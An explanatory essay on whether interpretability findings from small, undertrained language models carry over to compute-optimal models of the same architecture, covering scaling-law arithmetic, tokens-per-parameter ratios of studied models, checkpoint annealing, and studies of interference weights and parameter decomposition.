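# Do interpretability findings from undertrained small language models hold for compute-optimal models of the same architecture?

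## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers usually study language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. The work is slow and gets much more expensive as models grow, so researchers often build a very small model to study, train it on a modest amount of text, and then draw conclusions about language models in general.

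*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread) analyzes a one-layer network whose prediction error was still decreasing when training stopped. Even if the paper's description of that network is entirely correct, it may not fit a model of the same architecture after much more training, because later training could remove structures that exist partway through.

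Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount an earlier case involving "selective" neurons, which respond to one class of output. These neurons looked like a promising way to understand a network until one group showed that they harm performance and another explained them as remnants of early training. Biderman and colleagues also fairly criticize most interpretability analysis for covering a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 language models, they typically don't know whether GPT-2 Medium also has it, or whether GPT-2 Small already had it halfway through training.

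### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a model would have a loss of 3.33 (roughly where the one-layer network ended up) if it always split its probability evenly among 28 tokens, including the correct one. Training lowers the loss in many small steps, and the learning rate sets their size.

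Most current language models are transformers. For every position in the text a transformer holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table, and each layer adds two updates to it. After L layers the stream is therefore a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

The attention update comes from several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings information from those positions to the current one in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds to the stream a fixed vector scaled by the result. The values these parts compute for a particular input are the model's activations.

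The embedding parameters are the entries in the lookup table and in the matching table that turns the final vector into scores for tokens. They are a small share of the parameters in a large model but can be most of them in a tiny one. In the one-layer network, they account for about 2.1 million of 2.9 million parameters. Any "per parameter" figure is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether it includes them.

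A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the related behaviour. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can also respond to several unrelated things when the model has enough dimensions for every feature.

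Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few columns from a large learned dictionary W, so that h ≈ Wz with most entries of z equal to zero. Training usually minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, and the researcher chooses the weight on the penalty. The number of features recovered therefore depends partly on the autoencoder itself.

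A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for a particular behaviour. The best-known example contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The induction head relies on information from a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means they remove or overwrite it, and see how the output changes. If the loss rises, the component was contributing to the model's predictions.

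A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point in a training run. Checkpoints let researchers examine the same network after different amounts of training without a separate run for each amount. However, training runs normally lower the learning rate towards the end, on a schedule fitted to the planned length. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a model whose schedule was planned to finish at that point. An early checkpoint is therefore a poor substitute for a model that completed a short run.

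### Three meanings of "undertrained"

The most precise meaning of "undertrained" also comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on many. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter with embeddings counted. A model below that ratio is undertrained, and GPT-3, at about 1.7, is the usual example. A model well above it is overtrained, normally on purpose, because a small model takes less compute to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Meeting the ratio does not show that anything inside the network has stopped changing.

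Many people instead use "undertrained" to mean that the loss was still falling when training stopped. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), a study of how well models perform when stored at low numerical precision, notes that earlier work often considered a model fully trained once its loss stopped falling. The two meanings conflict. Hoffmann and colleagues agree with previous work that compute-optimal training should stop well before the model reaches its lowest possible loss, so a compute-optimal model is still "undertrained" in this second sense. A flat loss curve is weak evidence of full training, because the curve also flattens when the learning rate reaches zero.

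The third meaning of "undertrained" compares a model with the ones people use. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 base models whose reports state both parameters and training tokens. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 below one billion parameters, 1,040 between one and ten billion, and 210 between ten and a hundred billion. These figures use developers' published parameter counts, which usually include embeddings. The gap from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 is widest for small models, which interpretability researchers often study. The gap also changes over time. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of individual models, lists Chinchilla at 20 in 2022, Llama 2-7B at 286 in 2023 and Qwen2.5-32B at 554 in 2024. A model can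 therefore become undertrained in this sense because newer models are trained on more tokens per parameter.

Authors switch between these meanings. In the low-precision study, "undertrained" describes models trained on up to a trillion tokens. For a seven-billion-parameter model, one of the sizes in the study, a trillion tokens is about 143 per parameter, or about seven times the compute-optimal ratio.

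Whether a model is undertrained depends on the standard used. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 million parameters, including embeddings, on 4 billion tokens, and the loss is still falling slowly when training ends. At 40 tokens per parameter, the model is overtrained by the compute-optimal standard. It is undertrained by the standard of the loss curve, and severely undertrained by the standard of deployed models, because the median for its size class would imply about 680 billion tokens. If the laboratory instead stopped at 1 billion tokens, with the learning rate lowered to zero, the loss curve would be flat and the run would look finished, but at 10 tokens per parameter the model would fall short of compute-optimal.

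"Undertrained" without a qualifier is best kept for the compute-optimal sense, because the other two definitions depend on the learning-rate schedule or on this year's products.

### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

In the weakest form of transfer, only the method carries over. For example, a sparse autoencoder applied to the better-trained model still yields features that people can interpret. This is worth knowing but establishes little, because a method can appear to work where there is no learned mechanism to find. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random parameters.

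A stronger claim is that both models have the same kinds of component, such as induction heads. A still stronger claim is that both use the same algorithm. Barez and colleagues call this "weak universality", and they use "strong universality" for cases where the internal representations also match. They find the weak form better supported.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. If one model's variants cannot be distinguished from the other's by the similarity of their internal activations, the score is close to 1 and the two models count as equivalent. The test task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went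 to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Models of different sizes matched within the Pythia family, a public suite built for research on training, with an average score of 0.73, and within the GPT-2 family, with an average of 0.92. The average between the two families was 0.13. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand Pythia-2.8B, which has 17 times as many parameters.

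That is the kind of justification small-model research needs, but it does not apply to undertrained models, because both Pythia models are overtrained. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller of the two and 107 for the larger, counting embeddings.

A stronger claim is that the same components do the job. Within one training run, this can be taken literally, because the third head in layer five is the same head at every checkpoint. In separately trained models, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the claim can mean at most that the responsible heads sit at a similar depth. Even that can fail between models trained for the same amount. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared copies of Pythia-14M that differed in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters. The copies learned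 to separate the senses of ambiguous words on much the same timetable, but the layer with the key attention heads varied. A difference in layer between an undertrained model and a compute-optimal one therefore means little until someone has checked how much the layer varies between seeds.

The strictest claim is that the numbers hold, such as the share of neurons that contribute appreciably on a given token. But the numbers can hold even when a less strict claim fails, because two models could have equally sparse activity in different neurons.

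### Trott's axes of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, offers a vocabulary for such comparisons. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data, and asks along which lines a claim about one instance might hold for another. In these terms, the cleanest test of an undertrained model keeps the architecture, size and initial parameters, and changes only the amount of data. Trott proposes five axes:

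- Functional: components that meet the same functional definition exist in each model, wherever they are.
- Positional: they sit in similar places, either absolutely (layer 3) or relatively (halfway up).
- Developmental: they emerge at similar points in training, for instance after two billion tokens.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways, as when one type of head always follows another.
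- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

The levels of carrying over fit onto these axes unevenly, as the case of induction heads shows.

| What carries over | Example | Trott's axis |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | A search for induction heads gives usable results in both models | None; the other claims presuppose it |
| The same kinds of component exist | Both models contain induction heads | Functional |
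| Both models use the same algorithm | In both, a previous-token head supplies the induction head | Functional and relational |
| The same components do the job | The induction heads sit at the same depth, or occupy the same region of weight space | Positional or configurational |
| The same numbers hold | The heads form after the same number of tokens, or make up the same share of all heads | Developmental for timing; none for the share |

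Trott treats function as the minimal standard and perhaps the only strictly necessary one. Matches on the other axes add confidence that two circuits are alike, but circuits can match on one axis and not another. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the previous token were consistent in when they formed but much less consistent in where. Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon map every new model from scratch, leaving no need to generalise, researchers would still need terms to describe how the maps agree and differ.

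The developmental axis needs care with small models because it measures training in total tokens, not tokens per parameter. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits begin to form at around 2 to 10 billion tokens. A model with 10 million parameters, including embeddings, reaches 20 tokens per parameter after only 200 million tokens. If that range applied to it, even compute-optimal training would end before such circuits appeared. The range may not apply, since the Pythia models process about two million tokens in each training step, and a run with smaller steps might form the circuits after fewer tokens. Still, failing to find a circuit in a tiny, briefly trained model is poor evidence that the architecture never forms one.

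## How the compute-optimal ratio is worked out, and where studied models fall

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a formula that predicts a model's final loss from its size and its amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, recorded the loss each one reached, and chose the constants in this formula to match:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, here including embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

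The calculation also needs an estimate of training compute. For each token, training takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Total compute for N parameters and D tokens is therefore C ≈ 6ND.

### Deriving the optimum

A fixed budget C ties size and text together, because a model with N parameters can then train on only D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only choice:

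L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

So a model has the right size for its budget when making it 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as giving it 1% more text. Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and solving gives the optimal size N* and the optimal number of tokens D*:

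N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio:

D*/N* = (1/G²)·(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β were equal, the last factor would drop out and the best ratio would be the same at every budget. They are nearly equal for ordinary text, so a single ratio can serve as a rule of thumb.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the constants and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a budget of 6 × 10^20 operations, C/6 is 10^20, and the steps are:

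- αA ≈ 167.6 and βB ≈ 762.9, so G ≈ 0.2198^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.1196
- N* ≈ 0.1196 × (10^20)^0.5126 ≈ 2.14 billion parameters
- D* ≈ 10^20 / (2.14 × 10^9) ≈ 46.8 billion tokens
- D*/N* ≈ 21.9

The predicted loss is 2.35, of which 0.27 comes from the model's limited size and 0.26 from its limited training text. Because α is slightly smaller than β, the best ratio falls by about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute. The refitted constants give a best ratio of about 18 tokens per parameter at the compute budget of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result.

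Predicted loss has a shallow minimum at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With the same compute budget, it rises from 2.35 to only 2.39 for a smaller model trained at 200 tokens per parameter, and to 2.40 for a larger model trained at 2. A compute-optimal run could reach those losses with about 35 to 40% less compute, so the difference matters a great deal for training costs. Its importance for interpretability is less clear, because the formula gives no reason to expect a qualitative change in the network at 20 tokens per parameter.

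### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the refit

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues gave very different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). As Hoffmann and colleagues summarise it, a tenfold larger budget should go into a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text, so tokens per parameter fall as budgets grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the later correction as a move from parameter-heavy training to a more even balance with data.

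Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their runs and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this biased the recommendation towards large models.

Later work gives more weight to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, and many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters, small enough for the omission to matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reanalysis by Pearce and Song found that including embeddings raised the fitted α from 0.135 to 0.366. With β at its refitted value of 0.366, the optimal model size would grow with compute C as C^0.73 under the lower α, the exponent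 Kaplan and colleagues published, and as C^0.50 under the higher one.

Another reanalysis, by Porian and colleagues, traced the gap to the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and optimizer settings that should have varied with scale. This summary comes from *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't include the lowering of the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, so the schedule probably explains less of the gap than people first thought, though it still matters a good deal when interpreting a checkpoint.

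In their correction, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways: by training models of fixed size for different lengths, by training models of different sizes with the same amount of compute, and by fitting the formula above. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the published constants for the formula implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit even worse. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants agree with the other two methods.

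The refit has weaknesses too. Besiroglu and colleagues had no access to the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. The individual constants are imprecise. For example, the standard error on B is 1,293, against an estimate of 2,085. The refit also excludes five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far higher than the formula predicts. Leaving them out matters little for planning a training run, but it means the formula is least reliable for severely undertrained models.

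### Where the guidance stands now

Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the rule depends on how parameters are counted. The model sizes reported in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its own architecture figures. All three ways of counting gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. But when they added a constant to every model's size, which is roughly the effect of including or excluding embeddings, the best ratio changed with compute.

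Newer data seems to lower the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models of 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, trained on 11 selections of web text. The best ratio was typically 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, counting embedding parameters. It showed no clear trend with compute and was similar however the text was selected. This fits an earlier DeepSeek result, mentioned by Besiroglu and colleagues, that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

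The amount of text in a token also varies, and one tokenizer may fit twice as much into a token as another. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models in which they could set the average number of bytes per token directly. The compute-optimal ratio of text to parameters stayed nearly constant when they measured text in bytes, at about 60 bytes per parameter excluding embeddings, but not when they measured it in tokens. A common tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token on English, so 60 bytes is about 13 tokens.

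Other recent disputes concern how the loss curve is fitted. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the popular method of training models of several sizes on the same compute budget and fitting a parabola to their losses. The method can be inaccurate because the true curve is not a parabola and the sizes tested are often not centred on the optimum. On the published data for Meta's Llama 3, it overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60% compared with a fit of the full formula. That error would waste only 6.5% of the compute budget, which is further evidence that loss changes little near the optimum.

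Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object that the formula adds two separate penalties, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In two grids of training runs, they instead found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. Their version raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which cuts prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The additive formula is least accurate when size and text are most out of balance, as in heavily overtrained small models. When extrapolated to the largest budgets, the two formulas give best ratios that differ by a factor of 100.

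Huang and colleagues independently found that a formula that simply adds the two penalties leaves an error about three times larger than one in which they interact. They fitted their formula to models with 60 to 271 million parameters, close to the sizes interpretability researchers use. With the compute approximation C ≈ 6ND, their constants give an optimum of about 21 tokens per parameter for a model of 100 million parameters and about 17 for one of a billion, excluding embeddings. The choice of formula therefore changes the optimal ratio very little for small models, although it matters a great deal for frontier models.

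Extrapolating far beyond the fitted runs is a concern for anyone planning a frontier model, but most models that interpretability researchers study lie within the range of those runs and need no such extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for constants that match four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard fit does. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap between the fitted runs and the target grows.

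Many researchers still use 20 tokens per parameter as a convention. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), for example, defines its training budgets as multiples of that ratio but notes that the best ratio for its own models and data may differ. For small models, it seems reasonable to treat the optimum as a band from about 10 to 30 tokens per parameter. By any of these estimates, a model trained on several hundred tokens per parameter is overtrained and one trained on 2 is undertrained. Within the band, whether a model counts as undertrained or overtrained depends on the data, the tokenizer and the counting method, and the label probably shouldn't matter much.

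### Why deployed models go far past the optimum

After training, a model uses about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, so its lifetime compute is closer to 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use). The second term grows with model size N but not with the number of training tokens D, which favours a smaller model trained for longer.

In the worked example, the optimal model for 6 × 10^20 operations had 2.14 billion parameters and a loss of 2.35. By the refitted formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would reach the same loss after about 133 billion tokens, or 133 per parameter. Training it would take a third more compute, but processing each token for users would take less than half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 88 billion tokens for users, which is not much for a popular service.

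The extra training needed grows quickly as the model shrinks. A model with 500 million parameters would need about 1.2 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,300 per parameter, and nearly six times the original training compute. Below about 310 million parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the penalty for limited size alone would exceed the target. The calculation leaves out other drawbacks, such as the harm overtraining can do to later fine-tuning.

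Developers now train many models well past the compute-optimal ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the median for dense models of its size class in the survey by Huang and colleagues. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the survey's median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter. These counts include repeated passes over the same text. However, Czech and colleagues observe that the largest model in a family is still often close to compute-optimal, presumably because it costs the most to train.

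### Where the models that researchers study fall

The same arithmetic gives the ratios below for models that interpretability researchers study. For the Pythia models, ratios that include embedding parameters use the rounded sizes in the models' names, and ratios that exclude them use the published non-embedding parameter counts. OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 1.5 billion parameters in total, despite its name.

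| Model | Training tokens | D/N, embeddings counted | D/N, embeddings excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | 98 million | 34 | 124 |
| GPT-2 Small | not published | 70–80 per pass over its text | 105–120 per pass |
| Pythia-14M | 300 billion | 21,000 | 250,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 300 billion | 4,300 | 15,900 |
| Pythia-160M | 300 billion | 1,900 | 3,500 |
| Pythia-410M | 300 billion | 730 | 990 |
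| Pythia-1B | 300 billion | 300 | 370 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 300 billion | 210 | 250 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 billion | 107 | 119 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300 billion | 43 | 47 |
| Pythia-12B | 300 billion | 25 | 26 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4 trillion | 2,700 | 3,700 |

OpenAI never said how long it trained GPT-2, but it reported about 40 gigabytes of training text, or 9 to 10 billion tokens at 4 to 4.5 bytes per token. A single pass over that text would put GPT-2 Small well above 20 tokens per parameter, and several passes would multiply that ratio.

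No model in the table falls below 20 tokens per parameter. Most are overtrained, several by a factor of 100 or more. A compute-optimal model with Pythia-70M's architecture would therefore have far less training than Pythia-70M itself, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Pythia-70M's ratio of 4,300 tokens per parameter is much closer to that of deployed models of its size than to the compute-optimal ratio.

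The one-layer model from the Transformer Circuits Thread is the hardest to classify. It is undertrained judged by its loss curve, but not by the compute-optimal ratio, and how far it exceeds that ratio depends on whether embedding parameters are counted. If they are, the model has 2.9 million parameters and was trained on 34 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula gives an optimum of about 30 for that size, so the model would be almost exactly compute-optimal. If embeddings are excluded, the model's ratio rises to 124, more than three times the optimum of about 37 given by the constants of Huang and colleagues.

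Both figures apply formulas to a model far smaller than any the formulas were based on, so neither is very reliable on its own, but the byte rule supports the same conclusion. The model's tokenizer has only 4,096 entries, so its tokens are probably shorter than usual. Even at one byte per token, the minimum, the model trained on 124 bytes per non-embedding parameter, about twice the 60 that Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend. Their rule is also based on larger models, with at least 50 million parameters, while this one has less than a million, but the rule would have to be far off for this model to be undertrained.

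### Size and ratio in a fixed-token suite

The Pythia models share an architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order, which makes them well suited to studying what changes with scale. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, so D/N falls as N grows, and comparing models of different sizes also means comparing different ratios. Pythia-12B has about 171 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, and its D/N is lower by the same factor.

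If some kind of neuron were common in Pythia-70M and rare in Pythia-12B, it may be less useful in larger models. Or it may be a product of extreme overtraining, in which case a 70-million-parameter model trained on 25 tokens per parameter wouldn't have many either. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the final models, because the ratio of tokens to parameters falls as model size increases.

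A suite with a constant ratio has a different limitation, because it can make the effects of model size and token count hard to separate. Cerebras-GPT, a family of models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, uses 20 tokens per parameter throughout. Kricheli and colleagues show that when D = kN and the exponents are equal, the two penalties in the loss formula merge into one term, (A + B·k^(−α))/N^α. Any values of A and B that give the same combined coefficient then fit the data equally well. Across about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs that varied model size and the amount of text more freely predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of comparisons.

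That result concerns fitting losses, and Pythia's fixed-token design is different, but a similar problem arises because each suite samples only one line through the plane of model size and token count. Two models of different sizes can have the same token count or the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but not both. This is another reason to keep the size fixed and vary only the amount of training text.

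### A checkpoint and a finished short run

Saved checkpoints seem to allow that comparison without any new training. Pythia-70M reaches 20 tokens per parameter after 1.4 billion tokens, so a researcher might treat the checkpoint nearest that point as the compute-optimal version.

That point comes at about step 670 of 143,000. Pythia's training configuration raises the learning rate over the first 1% of steps, so the rate is still rising at step 670. The nearest saved checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, are at about 15 and 30 tokens per parameter, and both fall within the warm-up. A run planned for 1.4 billion tokens would have finished its warm-up, trained at a high rate and lowered the rate again by then. The mismatch is smaller for larger models. Pythia-12B ends at 25 tokens per parameter with its learning rate reduced to a tenth of the peak, so it is the closest in the suite to a finished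 compute-optimal model.

The missing last phase matters because a high learning rate keeps the parameters jumping around a good solution without settling into it. Annealing lowers the learning rate so that they settle, and the loss drops, often sharply. It may also change the network's mechanisms, as it does with circuits in the OLMo models. If developers switch to selected data for the last phase, the checkpoint and the finished model also differ in their training data.

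Huang and colleagues trained a main run with a warm-up, a long stretch at a constant learning rate and a final decay. To get results for other budgets, they branched off from the main run and lowered the learning rate on each branch. Each branch produces an annealed model with a fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch.

A branch still differs slightly from the model a laboratory would have built for that budget, because it inherits the main run's other settings. Kricheli and colleagues cite evidence that the best weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and batch size (the number of tokens per step) also depend on tokens per parameter. For most interpretability questions, this difference probably matters much less than skipping the annealing.

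Branching also helps to explain why a structure in an early checkpoint is missing from the final model. Either the extra text or the annealing removed it. To test this, researchers can anneal the early checkpoint without changing the data, using few additional tokens. If the structure disappears, annealing is the likely cause, and a finished short run would probably lack it too. If it survives, the later text is the better explanation, and a compute-optimal model may well have the structure even though the overtrained one has lost it.

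## What small models have shown, and how they were trained

The findings that most need such a test come from detailed studies of single small models. Anthropic, Goodfire and OpenAI have each published one in which they try to explain a network's weights, the fixed numbers that connect its parts, as well as its activations. Anthropic trained its model on 34 tokens per parameter, counting embeddings, and Goodfire trained its model on about 780. OpenAI gives no token count for its individual models.

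### Interference weights in Anthropic's one-layer model

In their Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Turner, Wu and Batson wanted to read a network's behaviour directly from its weights. This is difficult because the parts of a transformer connect only through the residual stream, which has just 256 dimensions in the model they studied.

A virtual weight is the connection between two parts once the stream between them has been multiplied out. The simplest kind links the current token to a possible next token. If e_i is the embedding of the current token i, and u_j is the vector for token j in the output table, the virtual weight is their dot product:

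w(i→j) = u_j · e_i

This is the amount that token i adds directly to the score of token j, leaving aside what attention and the MLP add. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million such pairs, but the two tables contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight independently. Raising a useful one also shifts others, and some become large without being useful. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

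Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model also make odd contributions, with attention most favouring "ely" and the MLP favouring "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from every path.

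Two measurements help to separate useful virtual weights from the rest. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w into the score of token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)]

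Here s is the strength of the source (1 when "IN" is the current token and 0 otherwise), p_j is the model's probability for token j, and E is the average over a large sample of text. A large weight from the source to token j has almost no effect if p_j is close to zero whenever s is 1.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w·c_j]

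where c_j is 1 if token j really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. For a positive weight the first term is never above zero, because removing the weight takes probability from token j and gives it to the other tokens. Only the second term can make a positive weight helpful, and for "IN" to "utions" that term is always zero. The weight can only do harm.

The harm is very small, however. Suppose the weight raises the score of "utions" by 3 and the model still gives "utions" a probability of only one in 100,000. Removing the weight would then lower the loss by about 0.00001 nats each time "IN" occurs (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Turner and colleagues found the weight to be about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked those weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top places, and "T" and "E" came first and second.

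To bring the MLP into the analysis, the study used a transcoder, an auxiliary network similar to a sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Large virtual weights can be helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones point to pieces of Chinese characters. Ranking by effectiveness still leaves some interference. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, it moves some irrelevant Arabic-script tokens down the list but leaves harmful weights mixed with helpful ones.

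Multiplying out all the paths turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but the remaining model was still far too dense to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which implies more than 100 million helpful weights in a one-layer network. About 2.4% of all virtual weights would hold 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about eight million weights, and their effects may not simply add up when the rest are removed together.

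Turner and colleagues think the remaining density comes mostly from describing the model with these particular tokens and features, and that a better set of parts might give a sparser description. They say less about larger models, where their two measurements take too much compute to apply fully. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model, between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

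The paper calls the one-layer model "fully trained" in its discussion of related work, although the model's loss was still falling after 98 million tokens. A longer run should first reduce the interference weights that do noticeable harm, because training puts more pressure on them. Each training step changes the score of token j in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability, p_j, and the correct value, which is 1 if j comes next and 0 if it doesn't. For "utions" after "IN", that gap is just p_j, so the pressure to shrink the weight is about as tiny as the harm it does. Other changes to the embeddings might change this weight, but nothing would target it in particular.

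The share of helpful weights seems more likely to change. The model trained on only about six tokens for every possible pair of tokens, and common pairs took up most of that text, so it had little chance to learn the rare ones. More text would probably make some of the useless weights helpful, which would make the model denser in this description.

### Goodfire's parameter decomposition

Turner and colleagues left the search for better parts to future work. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to learn the parts from the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

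W ≈ u_1·v_1ᵀ + u_2·v_2ᵀ + u_3·v_3ᵀ + …

Piece c detects the direction v_c in an input x by taking their dot product, then adds that multiple of u_c to the output. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate overlapping mechanisms.

A second network estimates the causal importance of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that removing the piece, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Training pushes the importances down. To check them, it removes supposedly unimportant pieces in random amounts and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It also searches adversarially for the combination of removals that changes the predictions most.

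The adversarial search rules out decompositions that act as lookup tables. Such a decomposition could contain one piece for every training example, built to give the right output for that example and marked as important nowhere else. It would reproduce the training data perfectly without explaining anything about the network. It fails the stricter test, which also requires the output to stay right when some of the unimportant pieces are left in.

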